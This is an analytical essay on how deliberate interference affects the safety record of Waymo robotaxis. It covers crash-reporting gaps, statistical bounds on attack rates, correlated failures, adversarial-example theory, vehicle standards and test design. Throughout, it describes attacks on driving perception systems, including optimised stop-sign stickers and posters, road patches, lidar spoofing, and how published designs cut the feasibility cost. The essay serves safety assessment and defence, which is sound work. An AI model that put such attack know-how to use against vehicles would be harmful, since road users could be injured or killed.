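When someone throws eggs at a car, $d$ is close to one, because the car films the attacker and the eggs leave visible residue on the windows. For a poster that makes a car brake for a stop sign that isn't there, $d$ could be close to zero, because an engineer who reviews the recording may take it for an ordinary false detection. If there are no such poster attacks on record, the reason could be a low $a$ or a low $d$.

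### What a crash report records

NHTSA's federal reporting order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The definition has no test of intent. A car that stops for a ring of cones and hits nothing has not crashed under this definition. A car pelted with eggs has not crashed either, if the Denver prosecutors were right that the eggs did no damage.

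A collision that results from interference counts like any other. A driver who deliberately rams a Waymo causes a reportable crash, and so does one who accidentally hits a Waymo that cones have stopped in the road. Waymo includes both kinds in its comparison with human drivers because it counts collisions regardless of fault, and it confirms that this covers crashes into Waymos that have stopped unexpectedly.

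If a false stop sign makes a Waymo brake hard and two cars behind it collide without touching it, Waymo might have to report the crash. The federal definition includes crashes between other vehicles if the automated car's braking contributed to them. The comparison with human drivers would exclude this crash because it leaves out every crash without contact with the Waymo.

Some vandalism falls between these cases. A man who stamps on a windscreen is a pedestrian who hits and damages a vehicle, so a literal reader could call this a crash. The order has no separate rule for vandalism, and companies may interpret the definition differently.

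Analysts also cannot identify deliberate acts by filtering the crash data. NHTSA's guide to the federal crash files, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), lists 137 data fields for the reports that companies filed up to May 2025. They include the weather, the lighting, the speed limit and which parts of each vehicle made contact, but none records intent or interference. The closest is an option for lane markings that were "missing, degraded, or otherwise altered", which covers both worn paint and an attacker's stickers. No equivalent option exists for altered signs. Another field records whether the police are investigating, but they also investigate many ordinary crashes.

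That leaves the narrative, a free-text field of up to 4,000 characters. A company can describe an attack there, but only if it knows about one. If it hadn't noticed a sticker that made its car miss a stop sign, it would report only that the car failed to stop. The company may also claim that parts of the narrative are confidential business information, which NHTSA then withholds from the public file.

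Waymo classifies crashes by severity, city and type, and doesn't separate out deliberate acts either. But it publishes the day and location of each crash, whereas the federal files give only the month and city. An outside researcher could use this information to check whether crashes cluster at a place where someone later finds an altered sign. The data end in June 2026, so they include nothing from Denver.

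Stopped cars can do harm without a collision. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later counted 74, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Nobody proved that any of these incidents injured a person, but they took up crews' time and attention during emergencies. The cars in these cases had failed without being attacked, but a car that someone has deliberately immobilised could obstruct a fire engine in the same way without adding to the crash rate. A stopped car can also leave its passengers stuck with the people who stopped it, as happened to some passengers in San Francisco. If one of those people had hurt a passenger, the police would have recorded an assault, but NHTSA would not have received a crash report.

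### Why not just knock the sign over?

Everyone in these incidents used ordinary objects, which fits the argument of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The paper criticised research on defences against tiny changes to images, which often cited altered stop signs as the danger. It questioned whether someone who wanted self-driving cars to crash at an intersection would choose such a method. Designing a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise and effort, and the sign may not work on a car whose software the attacker has never seen. Knocking the sign over takes neither, and it works from every angle and in any light. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. People already knock over stop signs, and the paper includes a photograph of one on the ground.

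Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that an automated car must handle a missing sign safely whether or not anyone attacks it, because wind blows signs over and some intersections that should have a sign never had one. If the car can do this, an attacker gains little by hiding the sign with a sticker. A detector that resists tiny changes but misses more ordinary signs could make the car less safe.

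The argument is strong for stop signs, and the recorded incidents support it. It is weaker for attacks that have no simple substitute, since knocking something over won't hide a pedestrian from a lidar or make a car follow a false lane line. It also depends on the attacker not minding who notices or who gets hurt. An attacker who does mind might still prefer a more sophisticated method.

A subtle change to a stop sign lasts longer than knocking the sign down, because human drivers still see a stop sign and have no reason to report it. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a subtle change may also give an attacker better deniability and more time before discovery. Suppose that 40 robotaxis pass a sign each day. If the sign is knocked down and a road crew replaces it after one day, robotaxis pass it 40 times while it is down. If a sticker that looks like graffiti stays up for 90 days, they pass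 it 3,600 times.

Distance can also protect an attacker. The man in Denver had to stand in front of his target's cameras, but the lidar attack on the private road began when the car was about 110 metres away, and someone who hacks a billboard doesn't have to be at the roadside. However, the equipment for the lidar attack cost thousands of dollars, while cones cost a few dollars.

Copying could remove much of the need for expertise. If a working attack costs $D$ to design and $c$ to carry out each time, then over $n$ attacks the average cost is

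$$\frac{D}{n} + c .$$

As $n$ grows, the effort of designing an attack matters less, and people who could not have designed it can repeat it. Whether this happens depends on how well a published design works on cars in use. The rooftop tests are reassuring about stickers that hide signs, but the posters that pass for signs reportedly worked well on production cars. A software update can make a design useless, but only if the manufacturer knows about the design.

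The last reason is that some attacks affect only machines. Removing a stop sign endangers everyone who passes. In 1996 three teenagers died near Tampa, Florida, when a truck hit their car at an intersection where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three young people of manslaughter for removing it, though an appeals court overturned the convictions in 2001. Someone who resents robotaxis but does not want to kill anyone has a reason to prefer a sticker that people can ignore. But cones offer the same advantage, so optimised attacks are more attractive only to someone who wants the car to do more than stop.

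Some people also seriously endanger human drivers when they have nothing to gain from it. In April 2023, teenagers throwing rocks at passing cars near Denver hit several vehicles, then killed a 20-year-old driver. They needed no technical skill and no grievance against the people they hit. So it is only partly reassuring that Carlini and colleagues doubt anyone has much financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

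Aviation has a closer parallel to a sensor attack, because someone on the ground can dazzle a distant pilot with a laser pointer. The US Federal Aviation Administration received about 2,800 reports of laser strikes on aircraft in 2010, 7,700 in 2015, 13,300 in 2023 and 12,800 in 2024, or about 35 a day in 2024. Congress made aiming a laser at an aircraft a specific federal crime in 2012. Some of the increase in reports since 2010 may reflect better reporting.

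A laser pointer works on any pilot as sold, and its user doesn't have to design anything or know anything about the target. In that respect it is more like a traffic cone than an optimised sticker or a lidar spoofer. The aviation figures therefore suggest that crude interference with robotaxis could become much more common as the cars spread to more cities. Optimised attacks could also become much more common if someone made one as cheap and easy to use as a laser pointer. A printable poster that works on many cars would come close.

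## What do crash-free miles tell us about attacks?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. If attacks on perception caused no crashes in those miles, the rate of such crashes was, with 95% confidence, below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The mileage record doesn't show whether this is because the cars are hard to fool or because hardly anyone has tried.

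A car's total crash rate per mile has an ordinary part and a part due to attacks:

$$R = R_0 + aq .$$

$R_0$ is the crash rate in ordinary traffic, $a$ is the number of attacks a car meets per mile, and $q$ is the probability that it crashes when it meets one. $R_0$ and $q$ have to refer to crashes of the same severity. Many collisions injure nobody, so $q$ is lower for serious-injury crashes than for crashes of any kind.

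If there are several kinds of attack, each adds its own product to the total, $a_1q_1 + a_2q_2 + \dots$. A single average $q$ would be misleading because it would mostly reflect cones and eggs, the most common interference on record, and we could learn little from it about a laser that hides a pedestrian.

### One number for two unknowns

Without any attack-caused crashes, the rule of three gives

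$$aq < \frac{3}{271.3 \text{ million miles}} \approx 1.1 \text{ per 100 million miles}.$$

This limits only the product. Every row of the table has the same $aq$, and so the same one-in-twenty chance of a clean record:

| Crash probability $q$ | Attack encounter rate $a$ | Expected attacks in 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 per 100 million miles | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4.4 per 100 million miles | 12 |
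| 0.01 | 1.1 per million miles | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 110 per million miles | 30,000 |

Cars that had faced only about three attacks and crashed in every one would have the same record as cars that had faced 30,000 attacks and withstood nearly all of them.

Estimating $q$ on its own requires counting attacks as well as crashes. If $K$ attacks of one kind have caused no crash, the upper bound on $q$ for that kind is about $3/K$, so supporting a claim that $q$ is below 1% takes about 300 such attacks. If none of the roughly 30 incidents in Denver led to a crash, $q$ is below about 10% for cones and eggs, and still unknown for stickers.

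Crash reports have no field for attacks, so it is also hard to check that no attack caused a crash. But Waymo counts crashes regardless of their cause, so its figures put an upper limit on the harm from unnoticed attacks. The fleet had about three serious-injury crashes over the whole distance. Even if attacks had caused all three, the upper bound on the rate of such crashes would be 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 21 for serious-injury crashes from all causes.

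The limit is much looser for injuries of any severity. About 180 crashes involved an injury, and if attacks had caused all of them, the upper bound would be 0.76 crashes per million miles. Neither count includes crashes between other vehicles behind a Waymo that brakes for a false sign.

### A rate that people can change

The bound applies to miles the fleet has already driven. If the fleet drove $N_t$ miles in week $t$, a clean record limits the average

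$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t N_t\, a_t\, q_t ,$$

which contains no information about $a$ next week. For ordinary hazards this matters less, because next week's traffic will usually resemble last week's. Rain doesn't become more frequent because cars drive badly in it. Attackers, however, can look for a place where a mistake is dangerous and wait until nobody is watching. They can copy a method that worked for someone else, and publicity can bring in people who hadn't thought of it. In San Francisco in 2023, the activists who put cones on robotaxis spread the method through videos.

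Suppose the fleet met only two attacks in its 271.3 million miles, each with a probability $q = 0.25$ of causing a crash. There is a 56% chance that neither did. Then someone puts up an equally effective poster at a spot that 40 robotaxis pass in a day. The expected number of crashes is ten. Because the fleet drives about 570,000 miles a day, the attack rate $a$ for that day rises from 0.7 per 100 million miles to 70 per million, almost 10,000 times as high. No one could have predicted this from the earlier miles, because neither the cars nor ordinary traffic had changed.

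As a fleet grows, some attacks contribute less to $a$, but others don't. One man in a Corolla can stop only a limited number of cars a week, so his contribution to $a$ falls as the fleet drives more. A poster affects every robotaxi that passes it, and a fleet twice the size will send about twice as many past, so the poster's contribution to $a$ stays about the same.

The value of $q$ also changes. A software update may remove the weakness that an attack exploits or introduce a new weakness, and attackers can improve their designs. We can't tell from a record that pools many software versions whether $q$ has risen or fallen.

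### Forty cars at one spot

Ten crashes is only the average for the 40 cars. The actual number depends on whether the cars fail independently, and there is some evidence that cars with the same software do not.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. Nobody had intended to confuse the cars, but the pickup's unusual position led both to make the same error.

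By the end of March 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 220 million miles with low crash rates, but floods in April exposed another weakness its cars shared. On 4 April an empty Waymo got stuck in high water in San Antonio, and on 20 April floodwater swept another into a creek, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Others stalled on a flooded street in Austin. On faster roads, the software could slow the car for standing water and then drive into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, with an estimated defect rate of 100%, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

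The rooftop tests of sign stickers by Wang and colleagues provide similar evidence. Attacks succeeded in six of the 90 drives, and all six drives came from just two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. If the successes were spread randomly across the drives, the chance of this pattern would be less than one in a million.

For $n$ cars whose failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number of crashes is

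$$\mathrm{Var} = n\,q(1-q)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

At $\rho = 0$ the cars fail independently, and at $\rho = 1$ they all crash or all get through. For 40 cars with $q = 0.25$, the two extremes are very different:

| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| Chance of no crash | about 1 in 100,000 | 75% |
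| Chance of more than 20 crashes | about 1 in 5,700 | 25% |

Clustering also makes a clean record less informative. If 40 cars pass an altered sign without a crash and their failures are independent, $q$ is below about 7%. If they all fail or succeed together, the 40 passes amount to a single trial, and $q$ could be as high as 95%.

The same problem affects the bound for the whole fleet, because the rule of three assumes that crashes occur independently. If each successful attack causes ten crashes before anyone stops it, the absence of crashes gives an upper bound of 1.1 successful attacks per 100 million miles, and therefore 11 crashes over the same distance.

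Real cars would fall somewhere between the extremes, because they pass a sign at different times of day, in different lanes and with different traffic around them. Forty crashes at one spot are also implausible, because police would close the road. If the 40 cars arrive over 16 hours, they are 24 minutes apart on average, and a company that recognises the cause can reroute the rest. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather on the day of the second San Antonio flood. When cars share a weakness, one remedy can work for all of them, which is an advantage that human drivers don't have.

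That advantage depends on noticing the problem. In Phoenix, the second car arrived before anyone had acted. An attack with a $q$ of 0.01 could be harder to stop than one with a $q$ of 1, because the first crash would come after about 100 passes on average, or two and a half days at 40 cars a day. Until then, the cars might run a stop sign repeatedly without hitting anything.

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai explains that the company has replaced many specialised models with fewer, larger ones. A separate safety system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and serves as a backstop if a path risks a collision. These design choices affect all Waymo's cars alike, so if the check catches the effect of an attack on one car, it will probably catch it on the next. An effect it misses on one car may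 also be a problem for others.

### Rare errors can be close by

A low error rate doesn't necessarily make errors hard for attackers to find. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated how far away the nearest error of one kind should be.

Start with a picture that a model classifies correctly, and treat its $n$ colour values as the coordinates of a point in a space with $n$ dimensions. Random noise of size $s$ adds to each value an independent amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the errors and lies at distance $d$ from the picture. The noise has a component in every direction, but only the component at right angles to the boundary can carry the picture across. That component also has a normal distribution with standard deviation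 $s$. The share $m$ of noisy pictures that the model gets wrong is therefore

$$m = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-m),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The total length of the noise is much greater, typically $s\sqrt{n}$, because the noise adds up over all the dimensions. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so $n = 150{,}528$ and the typical length is about $388s$.

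| Share of noisy pictures misclassified | Distance to the nearest error | Typical distance to a noisy picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2.3s$ | $388s$ |
| 1 in a million | $4.8s$ | $388s$ |
| 1 in a billion | $6.0s$ | $388s$ |

Even if only one noisy picture in a billion causes an error, the nearest picture that causes one is about 65 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is. Random noise spreads its changes over 150,528 directions, nearly all of them harmless, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that leads to the error. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten million, from one in a hundred to one in a billion, makes the nearest error only about 2.6 times as far away.

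Ford's team checked whether real networks behave like this, using models trained on two standard picture collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the model was wrong 1% of the time, then ran an attack to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. In one example, an ImageNet model mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture for a miniature poodle. The typical noise had a length of about 31, and the formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong answer counted, it found an error at 0.024.

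A theorem shows that, whatever the shape of the region of errors, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-m)$ of an error. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from the typical noisy picture. The theorem doesn't cover the original picture without noise, which could be further from any error. This was the case for a model that recognizes handwritten digits, which special training made more resistant to small deliberate changes without improving its accuracy in noise.

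The error rate $m$ in this calculation is the share of errors among copies of one picture with random noise on every pixel, so crashes per mile can't take its place. Ordinary mistakes also may not show where an attacker would find errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled classification task with training that approximated unlimited data. The model's ordinary errors were mostly close to the true border between the classes, on pictures that were also harder for people. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Allowing only changes that kept a picture within the range the task could produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%.

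The distances don't apply directly to stickers, because the calculation adds up small changes over the whole picture, while a sticker makes a large change in one place. A slightly altered picture that causes an error may also be impossible to print, or the error may disappear when the car sees it from another angle. The result is still a reason to doubt that a model must be far from failure if it rarely fails under random variation.

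A defence against attacks can make a car worse at ordinary driving. Ford and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks correctly classified about 55% of pictures with severely reduced contrast, compared with about 85% for the ordinary model. It also did worse in fog. A defence that lowered $q$ but made a car worse in fog would raise $R_0$. It would reduce the total crash rate only if $aq$ fell by more than $R_0$ rose, and so far fog is more common than attacks.

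### How far Waymo's argument goes

Waymo points to its cars' crash rates when asked whether they can handle everything that humans handle over a lifetime. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it regularly meets cars that run red lights and pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. Waymo argues that if its cars couldn't handle many such situations, their crash rates would not be so much lower than those of human drivers.

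For common situations this is a good argument. The crash rate is a sum over situations, $R = \sum_i p_i f_i$, and no term can be larger than the total. If a situation occurs $p_i$ times per mile, its crash probability therefore satisfies

$$f_i \le \frac{R}{p_i}.$$

A situation that comes up once in 10,000 miles comes up 100 times per million miles. The fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so even if this situation causes all of them, it leads to an injury crash at most 0.67% of the time.

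The argument even covers many situations that a driver meets only once in a lifetime. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, which makes a lifetime about 880,000 miles. The fleet has therefore met a typical once-in-a-lifetime situation about 300 times. By the formula, the injury-crash rate could be as high as 59% in one such situation, but the average across a hundred of them can't exceed 0.59%. Waymo claims only that its cars can handle "many" challenging situations, and the data support that.

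They also support a claim about ordinary things that resemble attacks, such as the graffiti, worn lane lines and pictures of people on buses that are common in cities. If a car passes one every ten miles, fewer than seven in a million of these encounters can end in an injury crash, so someone who sticks a random pattern on a sign will almost certainly do no harm.

The argument fails for situations that occur less often than the crashes themselves. A situation that arises less than once in about 1.5 million miles could end in an injury crash every time and still be consistent with the overall rate of 0.67 per million miles. Attacks that use an optimised sticker or a laser aimed at a lidar may well be that rare.

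A car can also fail repeatedly without crashing. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* says the Austin school district reported 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November 2025 that software updates were in place. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed the updated version performed better than human drivers in these situations.

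NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a later case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may be correct. But because no crash occurred, the encounter would count as uneventful driving in an injury rate. So would a car missing an altered stop sign at an empty intersection.

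Thirumalai writes that it is impossible to find every edge case on the road, and that Waymo supplements road miles with closed-loop simulation to test rare events before its cars encounter them.

### How many attacks would cancel the advantage?

The low crash rate also provides a margin. Human drivers would have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the same streets, and Waymo's cars have about 0.01. Since the fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, attacks would cancel the advantage if they caused

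$$(0.21-0.01)\times 4 = 0.8$$

serious-injury crashes a week, or about 42 a year. This agrees with Waymo's estimate that its cars prevent one such crash every eight days. The break-even rate of 0.20 per million miles is about 18 times the bound of 1.1 per 100 million for a clean record. At the present scale, it would take a sustained series of attacks, each with a good chance of seriously hurting someone, to make the fleet as dangerous as human drivers.

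How many attacks that means depends on $q$, here the probability that an encounter ends in a serious-injury crash. At $q = 0.25$ it would take about three encounters a week across the whole fleet, and at $q = 0.01$ about 80. Few attackers would be needed if they could reach many cars. A single altered sign that 40 robotaxis pass every day would produce 280 encounters a week, and could cancel the whole fleet's advantage if one pass in 350 ended in a serious-injury crash. But the sign would have to keep working week after week, and a series of serious crashes at one intersection would be hard to miss.

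A short attack could worsen the average for a long time. If the 40 cars at one spot had ten serious-injury crashes in a day, the fleet would need about 12 weeks of ordinary driving to offset them.

The margin also varies by city. It is 0.37 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 0.09 in Phoenix, where human drivers crash less. Cancelling the advantage in Phoenix would take about a quarter as many attack-caused crashes per mile as in San Francisco. The fleet-wide margin is uncertain too. It falls from 0.20 to about 0.18 at the upper end of the confidence interval for Waymo's rate, which lowers the break-even to 0.7 attack-caused crashes a week.

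Regulators and Waymo would probably act long before attacks reached the break-even level. California barred Waymo from freeways after encounters that, according to the company, caused no collisions. The break-even level is useful for comparing risks, but nobody has agreed to accept that much harm.

### Which claims survive

Waymo claims to have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. That claim holds whether attacks were absent or unnoticed, because the count would include any crashes they caused. The IIHS finding likewise holds for the miles in its study. A forecast that the fleet will stay safer than human drivers also holds if attacks cause fewer than about 0.8 serious-injury crashes a week at the present mileage and the ordinary crash rate doesn't rise.

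The record does not show that the cars are hard to fool, because that depends on $q$ alone and the miles limit only the product $aq$. It also does not show that they will remain safer however many people attack them, because the data set no upper limit on $a$. More miles of the same kind would not change this. Another 271.3 million miles without an attack-caused crash would halve the bound on $aq$ to about 0.55 per 100 million miles, but if the cars met no attacks in those miles, $q$ would be as uncertain as before.

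Waymo describes its figures more carefully than either of those claims does. It calls them retrospective and says they are not meant to establish whether a car is "safe enough". Before each release, the company makes that judgment using a safety case, a structured argument from test results and other evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. Any evidence that $q$ is low would have to come from the safety case.

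## What should a safety claim say about attackers, and how could it be tested?

A safety claim should state how a car performs in ordinary traffic, how it performs against attackers with specified capabilities, and how quickly its operator would notice and stop a rise in attacks. Existing rules require parts of this, but they treat faults, ordinary mistakes and attacks separately, and an altered road sign doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

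### Which standard covers a sticker?

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera. Sticker and laser attacks fall outside the standard because a camera that takes a sharp picture of a sticker has no fault, and neither does a lidar that registers a laser pulse as an echo.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in low sun. Graffiti on a stop sign is one of these hazards, because a detector ought to cope with it. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it could cover a sticker put up by a bored teenager and exclude an identical one designed to fool cars, even though the detector would make the same mistake.

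ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to protect a car's electronics against attack, from the first design until the car is scrapped. Its legal counterpart is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Authorities in countries that apply R155 may approve a new type of vehicle only if it complies. R155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and an annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider.

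A false lidar echo fits this list fairly well. One entry is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors". Another is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without changing the software, as a laser does with a lidar. The countermeasure listed for sensor interference is less suitable, because security controls for systems with remote access would not stop a beam of light. It would help more if manufacturers compared data from different sources, which the list suggests for falsified driving data.

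The list doesn't mention road signs or lane markings. A sticker arguably manipulates the information a camera collects, as the magnet does with the gearbox sensor, but the entry is about physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and a road sign isn't part of the vehicle. Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk", and after nine years of published sticker attacks it would be hard to call them irrelevant. Still, an unlisted threat gets attention only if someone decides it matters, whereas manufacturers have to consider every listed one.

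Approval depends largely on how a company manages risk. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, calls the process audit-based and describes interviews with the people involved. Authorities must also test a vehicle, but they test a sample of its security measures and focus on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rated high. If the manufacturer rates sticker attacks as a low risk, the authority is less likely to test for them.

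UL 4600, a standard from the safety organisation UL, covers the whole safety case for a self-driving vehicle. It leaves detailed security engineering to other standards, so how well the safety case addresses attacks depends largely on which ones the company includes.

| Standard or rule | Subject | Altered sign | Spoofed lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Mistakes without a fault | Only as ordinary graffiti or damage | Only as accidental interference |
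| ISO/SAE 21434 and R155 | Attacks on vehicle electronics | Arguable; not on R155's list | Yes |
| UL 4600 | The whole safety case | If the company includes it | If the company includes it |

### The rules of 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a matching UN Regulation (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

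Neither regulation was fully in force by late 2026. The matching regulation, No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations notice of 30 July (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's January *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on the draft explains that a country may decline to do so if it gives its reasons. The June vote therefore put no new duties on American robotaxi companies.

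Both regulations require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts with a single performance number that every car would have to reach. In a March meeting summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A company could therefore include a claim about attackers in its safety case, but the regulations don't prescribe what form that claim should take.

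*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the UN regulation on automated driving requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, by preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. Taken literally, this should cover many attacks on perception. Published research has made them foreseeable, and a competent human would stop at a sign with a few stickers on it, or for a pedestrian whom a laser had hidden from the lidar. However, the regulation follows R155 on cybersecurity, which doesn't list altered signs. A company might deal with stickers in its R155 documents, its safety case, both or neither.

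Reporting has a similar gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which companies would report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's computers. This is broader than the earlier wording, which covered only units that an attacker had compromised. But a roadside poster doesn't obviously threaten a control unit, so a company might not report it.

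The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules require the absence of "unreasonable risk", including risk from false or missed detections and from foreseeable misuse by other road users. Risk is unreasonable if its "overall level" is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition allows "overall" to mean an average over all driving, in which case a rare attack hardly affects the result. It also allows a comparison with a human driver passing the same altered sign, in which case one sticker that reliably fools the car could be enough for it to fail.

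The clearest EU text on altered objects outside the car concerns parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for cars with automated valet parking to be sold in unlimited numbers. The EU had capped driverless vehicles at 1,500 registrations per type each year. These cars park themselves at no more than 30 km/h and may use markers in the car park to find their position. If a car relies on information from outside, the "security of such information shall be ensured", which should cover someone altering a marker. The approval authority can also ask for additional test scenarios, so it could include an altered marker in the tests.

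The companies are the main public source of information about robotaxis on American streets. Waymo relies on its safety case to address attacks, and its published descriptions of that process list cybersecurity among the subjects it reviews before a release. But the company doesn't appear to have published how often its cars make mistakes when a sign has been altered or a laser is aimed at a lidar.

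### Feasibility instead of frequency

Security engineers seldom know how often an attack will happen, so they estimate how hard it would be and how much harm it could do. ISO/SAE 21434 offers several methods for this. One gives an attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment it requires. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

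The table applies this method to the Dirty Road Patch attack on OpenPilot and to flooding a lidar that lacks pulse fingerprinting. The ratings are illustrative, and another assessor could choose different ones. Each attack appears twice, once for a team that has to develop it and once for someone who gets a finished design or device.

| Factor | Patch, developed from scratch | Patch, finished design | Lidar attack, developed from scratch | Lidar attack, finished device |
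|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 | Several experts: 8 | Proficient user: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Custom-built: 7 | Specialised: 4 |
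| Total | 27 | 5 | 36 | 12 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | Very low | High |

Access is rated moderate in every column because an attacker has to lay a large sheet on a road in use or keep a clear line of sight to an approaching car. Both attacks get the standard's highest severity rating because either could kill someone.

If someone publishes a working patch or sells a working device, feasibility goes from the lowest category to the highest without any change to the car. A rating is therefore useful only with a date and a description of the attacker. The rating also depends on the target. OpenPilot's code is public, but if only a few employees can see a robotaxi's software, the knowledge factor alone can add 11 points for an attacker who needs that software.

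The attack encounter rate $a$ can't be inferred from feasibility. Putting cones around a robotaxi would score close to zero points, but nobody could have predicted from that score that one man in Denver would do it about 30 times. Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars*, which uses a different rating method, rates threats that require advanced skills as low-risk because they are less likely to affect everyday drivers. That is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it stops working once somebody sells the attack as a product.

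The ratings don't give the crash probability $q$ either, because the points measure the attacker's effort and the severity describes how bad the outcome could be. An engineer also can't multiply the points by miles to get a number of crashes, because an attack with 26 points isn't twice as hard as one with 13. The five factors are more useful for describing the attacker that a test is meant to represent.

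### What a small number of runs can prove

The rule of three is too rough for a handful of test runs. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent run, it fails in all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives the exact upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
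| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Three failed attacks in a row, as in most of the rooftop sign tests, could therefore come from an attack method that works more than half the time. If the attack succeeds once, the testers need 93 runs in total to show that its success rate is below 5%, and if it succeeds twice they need 124. They also have to fix the number of runs in advance, because a team that starts again after every success will eventually get 59 runs in a row without one, even against a fairly good attack.

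The formula assumes independent runs, but 59 drives past one poster on one afternoon have a lot in common. If the results have a correlation of $\rho$, the runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 59 runs are worth about nine, and the attack could still succeed 29% of the time. Testers can reduce the correlation by printing new copies of the poster, testing on different days and using more than one car.

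Even a good result applies only to one attack, one software version and one set of conditions. Testing four attacks in three kinds of light and at three speeds gives 36 combinations. At 59 runs per combination and ten minutes per run, that is 2,124 runs, or 354 hours of track time.

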